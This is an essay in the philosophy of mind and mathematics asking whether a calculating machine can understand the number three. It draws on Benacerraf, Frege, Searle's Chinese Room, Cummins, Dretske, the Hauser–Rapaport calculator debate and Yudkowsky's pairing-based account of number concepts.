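# Can an AI That Computes Arithmetic Understand the Concept of "Three"?

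## What it could mean to understand "three"

The question of whether a machine can understand a number, as opposed to computing with it, belongs to the philosophy of mind, the philosophy of mathematics and artificial intelligence. It arises even with a pocket calculator. Suppose someone presses 3, +, 4 and =, and the display shows 7. One observer thinks the calculator has worked out something about three, because it added 3 and 4. Another thinks that current ran through some switches and lit up a shape, and that only the people reading the display have a number in mind. They agree about the keys, the circuits and the answer, so opening the case would not settle their disagreement, which is about what it would take for anything inside the calculator to be about three.

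The philosopher John Searle, the best-known defender of the sceptical view, argued in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) that running a program is never enough by itself for understanding. Opponents answer that a machine could understand a number if it had built up the concept from its own experience and could apply it to anything, including its own thoughts. To judge between these views, we need some idea of what three is and what people who understand it can do.

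### Signs, numbers and collections

A numeral is a sign for a number. "3", "three", "III" and the binary "011" are four numerals for the same number. The number is odd and prime, but it doesn't have five letters, as the numeral "three" does. The shape of a mark alone doesn't determine which number it stands for. *What Numbers Could Not Be*, by the philosopher Benacerraf (1965), uses the example of "10", which stands for ten in decimal notation and two in binary. To tell which number is meant, a reader has to know which sequence of numerals the mark comes from.

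Cardinality is how many members a collection has. Three apples in a bowl form a collection with cardinality three, however they are arranged. Using "three" to say how many apples there are is the cardinal use of a number word. In the ordinal use, as in "third in line", the word marks a place in an order. If two people in a queue swap places, the queue stays the same length, but a different person may now be third.

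Counting connects the cardinal use to the ordinal. To count marbles, one says the number words in their fixed order while touching each marble once. The last word said marks a place in the order and also gives the number of marbles. Benacerraf distinguished this from merely reciting the number words, which is also called counting. A patient under an ether mask whom the doctor tells to count as far as he can is only reciting, which a tape recording can do without error. Benacerraf observed that someone can learn to recite without learning to count marbles, but not the reverse, because counting marbles requires a supply of words in the right order.

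What, then, does "there are exactly three apples in the bowl" amount to? Logicians can write it without any numeral. With F for "is an apple in the bowl", it becomes

∃x ∃y ∃z (Fx ∧ Fy ∧ Fz ∧ x ≠ y ∧ x ≠ z ∧ y ≠ z ∧ ∀w (Fw → (w = x ∨ w = y ∨ w = z)))

The formula means that there are an x, a y and a z, each of them an F, that no two of them are the same thing, and that every F is x, y or z. The inequalities prevent a single apple from satisfying the formula as x, y and z at once, and the last clause prevents a bowl of fifty apples from satisfying it.

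Benacerraf discusses the same analysis for seventeen lions in a zoo, where the only predicate left in the formula is "lion in the zoo". Seventeen is not a property of any one lion, and the word "seventeen" behaves more like "all", "some" or "few" than like "tawny". Likewise, three is not a property of an apple the way its colour is. The number depends on what one is counting, so the same socks can be counted as three pairs or six socks. Anyone who applies "three" therefore has to decide what counts as one item, tell the items apart, and notice when none are left over.

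### Matching, and what comes next

The formula deals with three apples and, given more letters, with four. It has no term for three itself, the thing that is prime and comes before four. The German logician Gottlob Frege wanted an account of numbers as objects in their own right, and he got a surprisingly long way from one thought about matching, which logicians now call Hume's principle, after the philosopher David Hume. The number of Fs equals the number of Gs exactly when there is a one-to-one correspondence between them, a pairing in which each F goes with one G, each G goes with one F, and nothing remains over. With #F for "the number of Fs":

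#F = #G ↔ F ≈ G

Here F ≈ G means that some relation R links every F to exactly one G and every G to exactly one F. Someone laying a table can make sure there are as many cups as saucers by putting one cup on each saucer, without counting or using number words.

In his *Grundlagen* of 1884, Frege derived the principle by defining the number of Fs as the collection of all concepts whose instances pair off with the Fs. Three is then, roughly, the collection of all concepts with three instances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frege's Derivation of Hume's Principle in the Grundlagen* sets out the proof. Suppose the number of cups and the number of saucers are the same collection. The concept *cup* belongs to the number of cups, because the cups pair off with themselves. It therefore also belongs to the number of saucers, so the cups pair off with the saucers. Conversely, if the cups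 pair off with the saucers, then whatever pairs off with one also pairs off with the other, so the two collections are the same.

Frege's later system had an axiom governing collections of this sort, and it led to Russell's paradox, the contradiction about the collection of all collections that do not contain themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frege’s Theorem and Foundations for Arithmetic* (1998) explains that one can drop the faulty axiom and start from Hume's principle instead. Second-order logic, which allows general statements about properties and relations as well as about things, then yields the standard axioms for the whole numbers, including the axiom that every number has a successor, the next whole number after it. Arithmetic can therefore be derived from matching and logic, but this doesn't settle whether people acquire their numbers that way. The philosopher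 Edmund Husserl objected that the most basic idea of "how many" comes from the practice of counting.

A rival account starts with the order of the numbers and introduces matching later. The sequence begins at 1, gives every number exactly one successor, and never ends or loops back. On this account, 3 is the successor of the successor of 1, and it is defined entirely by its place after 2 and before 4. This leaves open which objects fill the places.

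Benacerraf answered with a story about two boys, Ernie and Johnny, whose fathers are militant logicists, people who hold that arithmetic is really a part of logic. They learn set theory before they learn to count, and only afterwards do their fathers tell them which of the sets they already know are the ones that ordinary people call numbers. Both boys start from 1 = {∅}, the set whose only member is the empty set. For Ernie, the successor of x is the set that contains x and all the members of x. For Johnny, it is the set that contains x and nothing else. This gives

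Ernie: 3 = {∅, {∅}, {∅, {∅}}}

Johnny: 3 = {{{∅}}}

The boys prove the same laws of arithmetic and get the same results when they count marbles, but they disagree about whether 3 is a member of 17. Ernie thinks it is, because each of his numbers contains all the smaller ones, while Johnny's 17 has only one member, 16. Ordinary people can't settle the dispute when the boys consult them. Nothing that anyone does with the word "three" favours one set over the other, and Benacerraf concluded that 3 is not a set or any other particular object. Any object can be the third item in some suitable sequence. The sequence matters because, in Benacerraf's words, "the whole system performs the job or nothing does."

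Benacerraf required that one be able to work out, in a finite number of steps, which of two numbers comes later. He constructed a sequence that fails this condition by alternating the code numbers of valid logical formulas with those of the rest. No mechanical procedure identifies the valid formulas in every case, so none could recite the sequence in order, and it would be useless for counting. He also insisted that an account of number must include the use of numbers to measure collections. The American philosopher W. V. Quine had thought this unnecessary, because one can always match a sequence against a collection afterwards. Quine also held that numbers are sets, while Benacerraf held that they are not even objects. Paseau (2009), in *Reducing Arithmetic to Set Theory*, describes these as the conflicting positions that the 1960s left behind.

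Both disputes bear on machines, if arguments about numbers also apply to the states that represent numbers. A critic cannot show that a calculator lacks the concept of three just by opening it and failing to find three inside. A pattern of voltages can serve as three as well as anything else can, provided that other patterns serve as two and four. By the same reasoning, finding one pattern that appears whenever there are three apples is little evidence of understanding, because a pattern on its own has no place in a sequence. If Benacerraf was right against Quine, even a complete sequence is not enough until something connects it to collections.

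Perception ties numbers to collections in a cruder way. People can see how many items there are at a glance, without counting, up to about four, which is called subitizing. For larger quantities they rely on the approximate number sense, a rough perception whose error grows with the quantity. Forty dots are plainly more than twenty, but look the same as forty-one. Somebody with only these two capacities could pick out groups of three without knowing that three is one more than two. Neither capacity needs numerals, so a creature might have the reverse of a calculator's abilities, perceiving threes but being unable to calculate at all.

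### What somebody who understands three can do

A correct answer is weaker evidence of understanding than it seems. *Machine understanding*, a 2026 review by Chen, Grimm and colleagues, imagines two devices that predict how far an object falls in a given time. One looks up the distance in a table of past observations and gets 83% of a test right. The other computes it from Newton's laws, using d = ½gt², which ignores air friction, and gets 76%. Only the formula gives a correct prediction for a time that isn't in the table. The arithmetical counterpart of the table would be a card listing the hundred sums from 0 + 0 to 9 + 9. It gives 7 for 3 + 4 as reliably as a mathematician, but it has no entry for 30 + 40.

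So it makes sense to look for several abilities and to expect that some can occur without the others. The calculator can calculate with the numeral, getting 7 from 3 + 4 and 15 from 3 × 5, and putting 3 before 5. Applying the number to collections is a different ability, and it takes more than reciting "one, two, three". It includes handing over three spoons on request, finding out how many things are in a pile, and seeing that three cups are enough for three guests.

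Somebody who can do both might still have learned a trick that works only with spoons, so understanding three could also require applying the concept to new kinds of things and extending it to new numbers. Three knocks on a door, three Tuesdays and three arguments don't look or sound alike, but a person who understands three has no special trouble with any of them. The same person can also continue to numbers that nobody has demonstrated, because the rule that leads from 2 to 3 also leads from 5,729 to 5,730.

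The most demanding ability is to notice and explain one's own use of the number. A person can explain why the answer is three, catch herself counting a spoon twice, know that she counted rather than guessed, and count the steps in her own reasoning.

Tests of all these abilities can mislead. A poor result, as Chen and colleagues note, may hide a competence that would appear under other conditions, and a good one may come from tuning a system to the test. Some philosophers would also look at how a system acquired its abilities. Chen and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that sorts a picture into "class 949". On this historical view, the label is about strawberries because the training pictures showed strawberries. A machine that had learned "three" by dealing with groups of three things would have a history of that kind, while a calculator has one only indirectly, through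 its engineers.

Searle demands something different, intentionality, which he defines as the feature of certain mental states by which they are directed at or about something, as a thought of three apples is about apples. He grants that a computer asked for the sum of 2 and 2 will print "4", but he argues that the sign does not stand for four, or for anything else, to the machine. In his view, any meaning the sign has is in the minds of the people who program the machine and read its output. He wants the system's own states to be about number without a reader's help. Even a machine with every ability described above might not meet this demand, because Searle holds that a system could have human capacities in some area without any intentionality.

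Others reject the demand. Chen and colleagues trace one such view to Ludwig Wittgenstein, who identified the meaning of a word with its use. On this view, anyone who can use "three" properly in varied circumstances understands it, and there is no further fact to discover. The answer then depends largely on whether the abilities make up understanding or are only evidence of it. Someone who takes them only as evidence can accept every test result and still consistently deny that the AI understands "three".

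Philosophers also disagree on whether understanding requires consciousness. Searle's later work closely links the two, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* points out that his 1980 argument does not directly support the link, and that people who reject the link can hold that a program might produce understanding without consciousness. According to Chen and colleagues, earlier discussions tended to dismiss consciousness as a requirement, while some recent authors think that conscious imagining is essential. They give the example that people grasp the statement that the Sun is 1,300,000 times the size of the Earth much better after seeing a bowling ball next to a peppercorn. But while most people can picture three things, hardly anyone can picture 1,300,000 separate things, and it would be odd to conclude that hardly anyone understands that number.

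## The adding machine and the pocket calculator

In 1980, Searle argued against what he called strong AI, the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands. He replied that such a computer understands what his car and his adding machine understand, "exactly nothing". He contrasted this with his own partial understanding of stories in German, and put the computer's understanding at zero.

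Searle offered no argument about the adding machine. He wrote that the study of the mind starts with facts such as that people have beliefs and thermostats, telephones and adding machines don't, and that any theory that denies this is false. He knew that people say an adding machine "knows how" to add but not to divide, but he thought they were extending their own intentionality to it by metaphor, as people do with tools because tools serve their purposes. This wouldn't persuade anyone who wondered whether calculators understand numbers. But his argument about computers also applies to adding, and in some ways it works better there.

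### A room for sums

Searle had in mind programs by Roger Schank's group at Yale, which answered questions about short stories. In one story a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned and storms out without paying. Asked whether he ate it, the program could answer no, although this isn't stated in the story. Searle imagined himself locked in a room, doing such a program's work by hand. He knows no Chinese. He receives three batches of Chinese writing, with rules in English for matching the symbols by their shapes and handing some of them back. The people outside call the batches a script, a story and questions, and they call what he hands back answers. In time his answers become as good as a native speaker's. He also answers questions about stories in English, and from outside both sets of answers look equally competent, although he understands only the English stories.

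If running a program were enough for understanding, anyone who ran it would understand. Searle runs this one and doesn't, so running it is not enough, and a computer that runs it has nothing relevant that he lacks. He argued that a program works on the shapes of symbols (syntax), whereas understanding requires their meaning (semantics). Searle denied only that running a program could be enough by itself to make something think. He thought that machines can think, because brains are machines and they do, and he allowed that people might one day build a thinking machine.

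Now replace the Chinese with sums. A clerk receives slips of paper, each with two rows of the marks ▲ and ●. She works from the right-hand end, one column at a time. In each column she looks at three marks: the upper one, the lower one and one carried over from the column before. For the first column she uses ● as the carried mark. A card gives her two instructions:

- Carry to the next column whichever mark occurs more often among the three.
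- Under the column, write the mark that occurs less often. If all three are alike, write that mark.

When the clerk runs out of columns, she writes the last carried mark in front. Given ●●▲▲ and ●▲●●, she hands back ●●▲▲▲. She doesn't know that the marks stand for numbers, but the people outside read ● as 0 and ▲ as 1. In binary each place is worth twice the place to its right, so they have asked for 3 + 4 and received 00111, which is 7.

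This version avoids one objection to the original. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Robert Damper, who objected in 2001 that a program able to converse in Chinese was science fiction, and that people could learn little from such a fanciful case. A complete program for addition fits on a card. But the clerk, unlike a circuit, already knows about numbers, and after a few hundred slips she might notice that the marks behave like binary numerals. Searle could answer that the card gave her only practice with marks, and that she recognized the pattern using arithmetic she knew before she entered the room.

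It matters that the card contains rules rather than a list of answers. *Artificial Addition* (Yudkowsky, 2007) imagines a world where people add by instinct without knowing how. Their calculators store a table of sums that experts typed in for numbers from zero to one hundred. Entering 200 + 200 produces an error because the table has no entry for it. Philosophers conclude that machines only simulate addition. Others want bigger tables, more computing power, or a machine that collects sums from the web.

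They lack the clerk's card. Her two instructions work for rows of four marks or four thousand, while a table for all pairs of numbers with up to ten decimal digits would need 10²⁰ entries. A rulebook for addition therefore has to work for sums its writer never considered. It can only do this if its steps fit the way numerals are built, with each place worth a fixed multiple of the next. Yudkowsky notes that a processor can add large numbers because it holds them as ordered structures of 32 bits, or binary digits, and not as opaque labels. Searle's opponents can fairly say that such a rule captures something about numbers that a table of sums misses. But the clerk applies the rule correctly to sums of any length without knowing that they are sums.

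One speaker in Yudkowsky's story cites "John Searle's Chinese Calculator Experiment". The speaker argues that if you had rules for adding "twenty-one" and "sixteen" and translated the words into Chinese, you would see that the system contains no real numbers and does no genuine addition. The joke depends on the reader knowing that calculators can add. The people in the story don't understand addition, and they mistake their own ignorance for a limit on machines. The parody works against the inference that no adding takes place because the system contains only labels. It doesn't refute the claim that the person following the rules fails to understand what she is doing, which is all Searle's 1980 argument needs.

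### The whole room

Searle's critics most often replied that the whole system might understand, even if the person in it doesn't. Here the system is the clerk, her card and the slips. Searle answered that if the person memorized everything and worked outdoors, the whole system would be inside the person, who would still understand nothing. It is hard to imagine anyone memorizing a program for conversing in Chinese, but the clerk could memorize her card in a minute. She could then add ▲s and ●s in her head all day without learning what they are for.

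Several philosophers deny that the person who memorizes the program thereby becomes the system. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Cole and Ned Block say the result would be more like two persons in one head. Jack Copeland compares the case to parts of the brain that solve the equations needed to catch a cricket ball, although the person who catches it may be unable to solve them. The related virtual mind reply holds that a running program might create a new mind, distinct from both the operator and the equipment. In support, Cole argues that if the room were asked where it lives or what it had for breakfast, its answers in Chinese wouldn't be Searle's and would express memories and opinions that he doesn't have.

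This is a serious reply in the case of Chinese. Tim Maudlin holds that Searle never dealt with it adequately, while Stevan Harnad and Roger Penrose reject it, and the dispute remains open. The reply is much weaker for sums, because the slips that come out of the clerk's room express no memories or opinions and so give no reason to suspect that anyone is in there besides the clerk. It still leaves the modest claim that the room as a whole adds. Searle thought that even claims of this kind lead to absurdity, because the stomach also takes something in, processes it and gives something out, and one could describe that as running a program. That is a reason not to infer understanding from a program with the right inputs and outputs, but one can still say that the room adds, provided one doesn't also say that it knows what a sum is.

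### Swapping 0 and 1

Searle's 1980 Chinese room argument granted that the room contained symbols. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle (1990) decided that he had conceded too much. He argued that physics alone doesn't make anything a symbol. Somebody has to use it as one, just as an object shaped like a chair functions as a chair only for those who sit on it or regard it as a seat.

Searle considered a computer that multiplies 6 by 8. One may explain that it adds 6 to itself seven times, that it does this by converting the numerals to binary, and that at the lowest level it only writes and erases 0s and 1s. According to Searle, philosophers who like such explanations readily admit that nothing in the machine corresponds directly to multiplication, but insist that it really does handle 0s and 1s. He replied that the machine contains voltages, and that the 0s and 1s are no more in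 it than the multiplication is. Ned Block had described circuits in which 4 volts counts as 1 and 7 volts as 0, and Block himself called the assignment conventional.

A 4-bit adder is a circuit that adds two four-digit binary numerals column by column, as the clerk does. When engineers feed it 3 and 4, it produces 7. Someone could then reverse the convention by exchanging the labels 0 and 1 throughout, including those on the carries, without changing any voltage.

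| | Original labels | Labels exchanged |
|---|---|---|
| First number | 0011 = 3 | 1100 = 12 |
| Second number | 0100 = 4 | 1011 = 11 |
| Carry into the first column | 0 | 1 |
| Carry out of the last column | 0 | 1 |
| Four sum digits | 0111 = 7 | 1000 = 8 |
| Result, carry included | 00111 = 7 | 11000 = 24 |

The same physical event represents 3 + 4 = 7 under one set of labels and 12 + 11 + 1 = 24 under the other, and both equations are true.

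The clerk's card shows why. Her instructions depend only on which mark occurs more often and which less often, so they stay the same if ▲ and ● change places. Each column of the adder takes in three bits. Its sum digit is 1 when an odd number of them are 1s, and its carry is 1 when at least two are. Swapping 0 and 1 in the inputs turns k ones into 3 − k ones, which changes odd to even and "at least two" to "at most one", and vice versa. The sum digit and the carry therefore both flip, just as they do when the outputs are relabelled.

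One can check the result for whole numbers too. Exchanging the digits of a four-digit binary numeral turns the number n into 15 − n, since the two numerals together make 1111, which is 15. Let the original inputs be m, n and a carry c, with total t. Under the new labels they add up to

(15 − m) + (15 − n) + (1 − c) = 31 − t

and 31 − t is also what one gets by exchanging the five digits of the result. Here 31 − 7 = 24. The extra 1 in the sum comes from the wire for the first carry, which engineers hold at the voltage they call 0. Under the reversed convention that same voltage is a 1, and a circuit built to add two numbers becomes one that adds two numbers and then one more.

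The example supports Searle on an important point, that the voltages alone don't determine whether the circuit has dealt with 3 or with 12. Anyone looking for a three inside the machine would first have to choose a set of labels for them.

An observer cannot read just any computation into any circuit. Searle did argue that, on the standard definition of computation, the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules had the right form. He thought that a stricter definition could probably exclude the wall, but that computation would still depend on an observer. The adder leaves that observer little freedom. Where one reading gives n, the other gives 15 − n, and both hold for all 512 combinations of inputs, including those that nobody has tried. For some other circuits, reversing the labels makes the arithmetic wrong. A multiplier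 that produces 15 from 3 and 5 would, with its labels reversed, produce 240 from 12 and 10, whose product is 120. The observer chooses the labels, but the circuit then determines whether the result is correct arithmetic.

Exchanging the labels doesn't separate machines from people either. If patterns of firing in someone's brain represent numbers, one could also exchange the labels for firing and silence. Searle distinguished people from machines on other grounds. He held that a person doing long division consciously follows the rules, which explains what she writes down, whereas the machine only behaves as if it were following rules. He also held that minds have their mental content intrinsically, without anyone's interpretation. Both are claims about people, and the adder doesn't support them.

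### How a machine can add at all

Numbers are not voltages, gears or lit-up shapes, so it may seem puzzling that a machine could do anything with them. The philosopher Robert Cummins, in *Interpretational Semantics*, gives what he regards as the standard explanation. An adding machine takes a sequence of key presses (clear, first number, plus, second number, equals) and produces a display. Call this function from presses to displays g. The machine literally performs g. It performs addition indirectly, if there is an interpretation I, a way of assigning numbers to presses and displays, such that

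g(x) = y exactly when +(I(x)) = I(y)

The number assigned to the display is always the sum of the numbers assigned to the presses. The machine's construction has to guarantee this for all possible presses, including those no one has made. Cummins compares the arrangement to London's Tower Bridge. The lower span is the physical process that leads from presses to display, the upper span is addition, and the towers that join them are the interpretation.

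Cummins thinks it more accurate to say that an adding machine represents numbers because it adds than that it adds because its display shows numerals. If someone put the wrong labels on the keys and crossed the wires of the display, a user who pressed the key marked 3 would get nonsense. One could still work out which key serves as three by looking for the interpretation under which the machine adds, as an archaeologist would have to do with an unfamiliar adding machine. Calling the display scrambled assumes that its states have a meaning within the machine, apart from the shapes that people see.

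More than one interpretation can satisfy the formula, which weakens what sounds like a rebuttal of Searle, who held that any meaning in the machine comes from its users. If every numeral stands for twice its usual value, 3 + 4 = 7 becomes 6 + 8 = 14, and every other correct sum also stays true. A machine that can only add therefore doesn't distinguish three from six, but one that also multiplies does, because 3 × 4 = 12 would become 6 × 8 = 24, which is false. The more arithmetic the machine does, the fewer interpretations fit it. This is what we would expect on Benacerraf's view of numbers, which holds that a thing can serve as three only through its relations to the rest of the system.

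Cummins uses "representation" for the kind of relation that holds between a graph and its data, or between an equation and the path of a projectile. He treats this relation as relative to a chosen target, and thinks it is a misunderstanding to ask which of two systems a model "really" represents. He also distinguishes it sharply from intentionality. So he can hold that a calculator represents three without necessarily contradicting Searle, who holds that nothing in it is about three.

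Cummins and Searle do disagree about whether the machine adds. Cummins thinks it does if a suitable interpretation exists, even if nobody has thought of it, while Searle thinks an agent has to supply one. Cummins's view seems stronger, because people can be wrong about whether a machine's displays match the sums under a given interpretation, and can then discover their mistake, as programmers do when they find a bug. So although it may take a person to care whether a machine adds, that it adds is a fact about the machine.

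### Responding to signs and responding to meanings

The American philosopher Fred Dretske argued in *Minds, Machines and Meaning* (1986) that computers don't perform arithmetic, because they only manipulate electrical impulses to which people have assigned numerical meanings. He held that symbols carry information in the true sense only if they matter to whatever manipulates them.

Dretske had said more about what machines lack in a 1985 lecture, *Machines and the Mental*, which Beckermann (1989) quotes at length and replies to in *Bedeutungsverstehen als Kennzeichen des Mentalen*. His main example was a police dog trained to wag its tail when it smells marijuana. A state of the dog's brain occurs when marijuana is near, so it is a sign of marijuana, and it causes the wagging. But according to Dretske, what the state means plays no part in explaining why the tail moves. When he smells marijuana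 and wags his finger, he argued, the meaning of his inner state does help explain the movement. He concluded that dogs and machines respond to signs that have meanings but, unlike people, do not respond to the meanings themselves.

Beckermann objects that by this standard people don't understand anything either. If the meaning "there is a fire" made somebody shout, every sign with that meaning would have to make her shout, including sentences in languages she has never learned, and nobody is like that. Dretske could retreat to the view that the sign and its meaning produce the behaviour together, but then the behaviour should change if the meaning did. Beckermann imagines a dog, Hasso, whose owner rings a bell whenever there is food in the kitchen. One day the owner decides to ring it when it rains instead. The bell now means rain, but Hasso still runs to the kitchen. People who hadn't heard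 of the change would also act on the old meaning. The meaning somebody has learned to associate with a sign guides their behaviour, and dogs can learn such associations too.

Hasso has learned more than a fixed response. If he is already in the kitchen when the bell rings, he may just turn round. If the door is shut, he may jump out of a window and come back in through the garden, and if he isn't hungry, he stays on the sofa. Beckermann takes this variety as evidence that the bell makes Hasso believe there is food in the kitchen. He proposes that a system understands a sign if perceiving it normally produces a belief in the state of affairs that the sign stands for. He defines such a belief as a state that guides behaviour and that perception normally produces when, and only when, that state of affairs obtains. He sees no obstacle in principle to building a machine with such states, though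 he adds in a note that beliefs also need some mechanism to update them.

The objection works against Dretske's general claim about machines, but it doesn't show that a pocket calculator understands "three". A calculator can't sense the difference between three spoons and four, and it never learns to connect the key marked 3 with anything. It therefore fails Beckermann's test, though a more elaborate machine that could do both might pass.

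### The calculator that thinks

*Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing?* (Hauser and Rapaport, 2005) collects the papers from a 1991 debate in Chicago. In it, Larry Hauser defends his calculator, which he calls Cal, by arguing that calculating is thinking and Cal calculates, so Cal thinks. Most people accept both premises and reject the conclusion. Hauser recommends giving up the intuition that calculators don't think.

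Hauser takes each thing that Cal supposedly lacks and asks what would follow if we required it of people. If thinking requires consciousness, nobody can verify that anyone else thinks, yet we are confident that others do. Requiring free will raises a similar problem. Hauser suspects that Searle's demand for intentionality is really a demand for consciousness. He prefers Dretske's version, on which a sign needs a causal connection to what it signifies. But people blind from birth can talk about red, and Helen Keller's words meant something to her. Numbers are an even harder case for Dretske, since nobody perceives them. A person deprived of all outside sensation could still count her breaths, or the carries in a sum she was doing in her head. Hauser concludes that Cal can mean two by "10", its binary numeral for two, so long as it can count key presses or the repetitions of a step in its program.

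The remaining objection is that real thinking takes many connected abilities. Hauser imagines a laptop called Sparky that runs the same procedure as Cal. He argues that it would be odd to say Sparky calculates and Cal doesn't, just because Sparky can also do other things.

William Rapaport replies that the argument is sound but unexciting. If "thinking" means having at least one mental ability, then Cal thinks. If it means having all or most of the abilities that people have, calculating isn't enough. Rapaport finds it hard to see how anyone could deny that Cal calculates, since Cal carries out the right procedure. But he points out that little follows from this, because a person who never learned to add can still add by following instructions for pressing a calculator's keys, and may truthfully say that he doesn't know how to add. Cal cannot set itself problems or interpret its own answers,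 and one can't reasonably say that it knows what adding is, or what the number 1 is.

Rapaport then asks how simple something can be and still think. He imagines a machine that can only add, then one that can only add 2 and 3. Next he considers a piece of cardboard with "2 + 3 =" on one side and "5" on the other, an example he credits to the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, and finally a sheet of paper with the whole equation on it. He is tempted to draw the line between devices that carry out a procedure and texts that only record one, but he isn't certain.

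In his rejoinder, Hauser says the conclusion can't be as dull as Rapaport thinks, because Searle and Dretske both deny that calculators have even one mental ability. He also rejects the idea that "thinking" has two senses. Lake Michigan contains far more water than a glass does, he argues, but both contain water in the same sense. He adds that if thinking required most human abilities, his cat wouldn't think either.

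The comparison with the lake is a good one, and it makes Rapaport's two senses look like two amounts of the same thing. But the amount matters for the question of three. Hauser claims only that Cal has at least one state with content, not that Cal understands arithmetic, and he doesn't address Rapaport's list of what Cal can't do in his rejoinder. One can accept his whole argument and still hold that a calculator doesn't understand what three is.

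### A counter at the door

Rapaport and Hauser did disagree about whether a pocket calculator can count key presses. Rapaport flatly denied that it can, but he thought Hauser didn't need the claim, because Cal can link the numerals on its keys and display to its internal data structures, which serve as its numbers. He admitted that some would call these data structures numerals too, and a follower of Searle certainly would. Many simple calculators can count key presses in a limited way. If someone enters 0 + 1 and presses the equals key repeatedly, the display shows 1, 2, 3, which is how many times the person has pressed the key, a fact about the world outside the calculator.

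A counter wired to a turnstile does the same for people. Each person who pushes through adds one, so after three people the counter stands at 0011. Nobody has to type anything in, and it would stand at 0011 even if nobody looked at it. This is a very small instance of what Searle called the robot reply, the suggestion that a computer could understand if cameras and motors connected it to the world.

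Searle replied that anyone who suggests this concedes his main point, that symbol handling alone is not enough. He also thought that the connection adds no understanding. If he were inside the robot, some of the Chinese symbols could come from a camera and others could drive the motors, but he wouldn't know this and would go on matching shapes as before. The clerk's room could also be connected to a turnstile, so that a slip marked ●●●▲ drops onto her desk whenever someone passes. She would add it to the running total without knowing that people are going by.

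According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jerry Fodor answered in 1980 that this shows only that a man inside the robot's head is the wrong kind of connection. Another kind might be right, although Fodor conceded that nobody knew which. He later revised his position, but many philosophers still favour some form of the robot reply. Harnad agrees that symbols need to be grounded in perception and action, but he thinks that even a robot with grounded symbols would lack the feeling of understanding. Nobody has settled what kind of connection would be enough, or whether any would.

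The turnstile counter is a poor candidate. Its link to the world limits what its states could be about, but not to a single reading. If the labels 0 and 1 are swapped, the counter reads 1100, or twelve, after three people enter. In a hall with fifteen seats, twelve is the number still free. The same state can therefore be read correctly as three people in or twelve seats left, and nothing the counter does favours either reading.

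The turnstile counter also responds only to the movement of the bar. If two friends squeeze through together, it advances by one, and if a child plays with the bar, it counts guests who don't exist. An usher counting guests would notice both mistakes because she has some idea of what should count as one guest. Unlike a calculator, the counter has a connection to a collection, but it doesn't do sums. It would be easy to combine the two by wiring the turnstile to the calculator's equals key. The resulting device could total the week's visitors, but it would still count the two friends as one.

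## An AI that builds the concept for itself

The engineers who wired the turnstile to the calculator could add a second sensor to catch friends who squeeze through together, and then fix the next mistake, but they would still be the ones working out what counts as one guest. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) describes an AI that would instead work out number concepts from its own experience. Yudkowsky, who later wrote the story about a world where people add by instinct, was then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. The paper appeared in a book in 2007, but nobody built the AI it describes.

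His example is the number five, but the same procedure works for three. The choice of number matters more for people, who can recognize three spoons at a glance but not nine. The AI in the example can't do this, so it needs a procedure even for three.

### Why three is harder to learn than red

Yudkowsky (2001) wrote in a mailing-list post, *Re: Contextualizing seed-AI proposals*, that earlier AI programs had no real concepts, only names in the programming language LISP that served as placeholders for them. Such a program might contain the name THREE with links to the names NUMBER and ODD, but no concept for any of these names to represent.

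In his own design, the AI can check whether something it perceives fits a concept, and it can use the concept to change what it imagines. With the concept of red, it could recognize a red ball and picture a lemon turning red while keeping its shape and texture.

The concept of red is fairly easy for an AI to learn. Yudkowsky imagines a game in which red objects open a lock and the AI has to pick them out. The AI compares the objects that worked and finds that their colours are unusually close together. It stores the centre and spread of this cluster, then treats any colour near enough to the centre as red. Its vision already detects colour, so it only has to attend to colour and ignore size and shape. On the traditional view, people form all concepts this way, by leaving information out.

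Yudkowsky gives a puzzle that shows why this won't work for numbers. The strings "hcfrb", "yhumd", "exbvb" and "gxqrc" have something in common that "ndaxfw", "qiqa", "r", "rvm" and "zinw" lack. A reader who counts the letters will find that each of the first four strings has five. An AI that perceives letters and their positions but has no sense of number can't attend to this feature. It would have the same difficulty learning three, for which "rvm" is the only example among the nine strings.

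Yudkowsky wanted to get numbers out of simple parts that an AI would need anyway for other purposes. He didn't think the construction itself was mathematically impressive, since almost any simple parts will do. He pointed to Copycat, a program by Melanie Mitchell and Douglas Hofstadter that solves analogies between strings of letters, such as "abc is to abd as ace is to what?" Copycat links letters in one string to letters in another, using each letter only once, and favours sets of links that leave no letter out. Its programmers gave it a separate routine for counting letters, but Yudkowsky proposed that the linking could also do the counting.

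### Pairing with a remembered trio

Suppose that the AI has to find out whether there are three spoons on a table. With three in place of five, Yudkowsky's procedure goes like this:

1. Take the spoons as the target group.
2. Recall an exemplar of three, meaning some particular group from past experience, such as three cups on a shelf, and picture it separately.
3. Link one cup to one spoon, choosing only from those that have no link yet.
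4. Repeat until there are no unlinked cups or no unlinked spoons.
5. If nothing remains unlinked on either side, label the spoons "three".

With two spoons, one cup is left over, and with four, one spoon is left over. The AI does this without number words or counting the cups. It can start at any cup, because each link uses up one cup and one spoon, whichever they are. To hand over three spoons on request, it could add spoons until every remembered cup had one.

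It doesn't matter which trio the AI remembers. Any group that pairs off with the three cups also pairs off with three knocks on a door, so an AI that remembered the knocks would accept the same groups. Yudkowsky's AI only has to store one example and a way of testing other groups against it, whereas no machine could store Frege's three, the collection of all concepts with three instances. Yudkowsky credits Carl Feynman with observing that pairing sorts all groups into classes, one for each whole number. At first Yudkowsky thought it would be cheating to let an AI detect such classes, but he later saw no reason why a general intelligence shouldn't notice them.

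The AI can get further concepts by changing the rule about leftovers. The linking stops as soon as one side runs out, so there can't be leftovers on both sides. That leaves three possible results, and each concept accepts some of them:

| Concept | Nothing left over | Spoons left over | Cups left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly three | yes | no | no |
| At least three | yes | yes | no |
| At most three | yes | no | yes |
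| More than three | no | yes | no |
| Fewer than three | no | no | yes |

Yudkowsky's paper swaps "at least" and "at most". It allows leftovers in the target group for "less than or equal to", but if each of three cups is paired with one spoon and some spoons are left over, there are more than three spoons.

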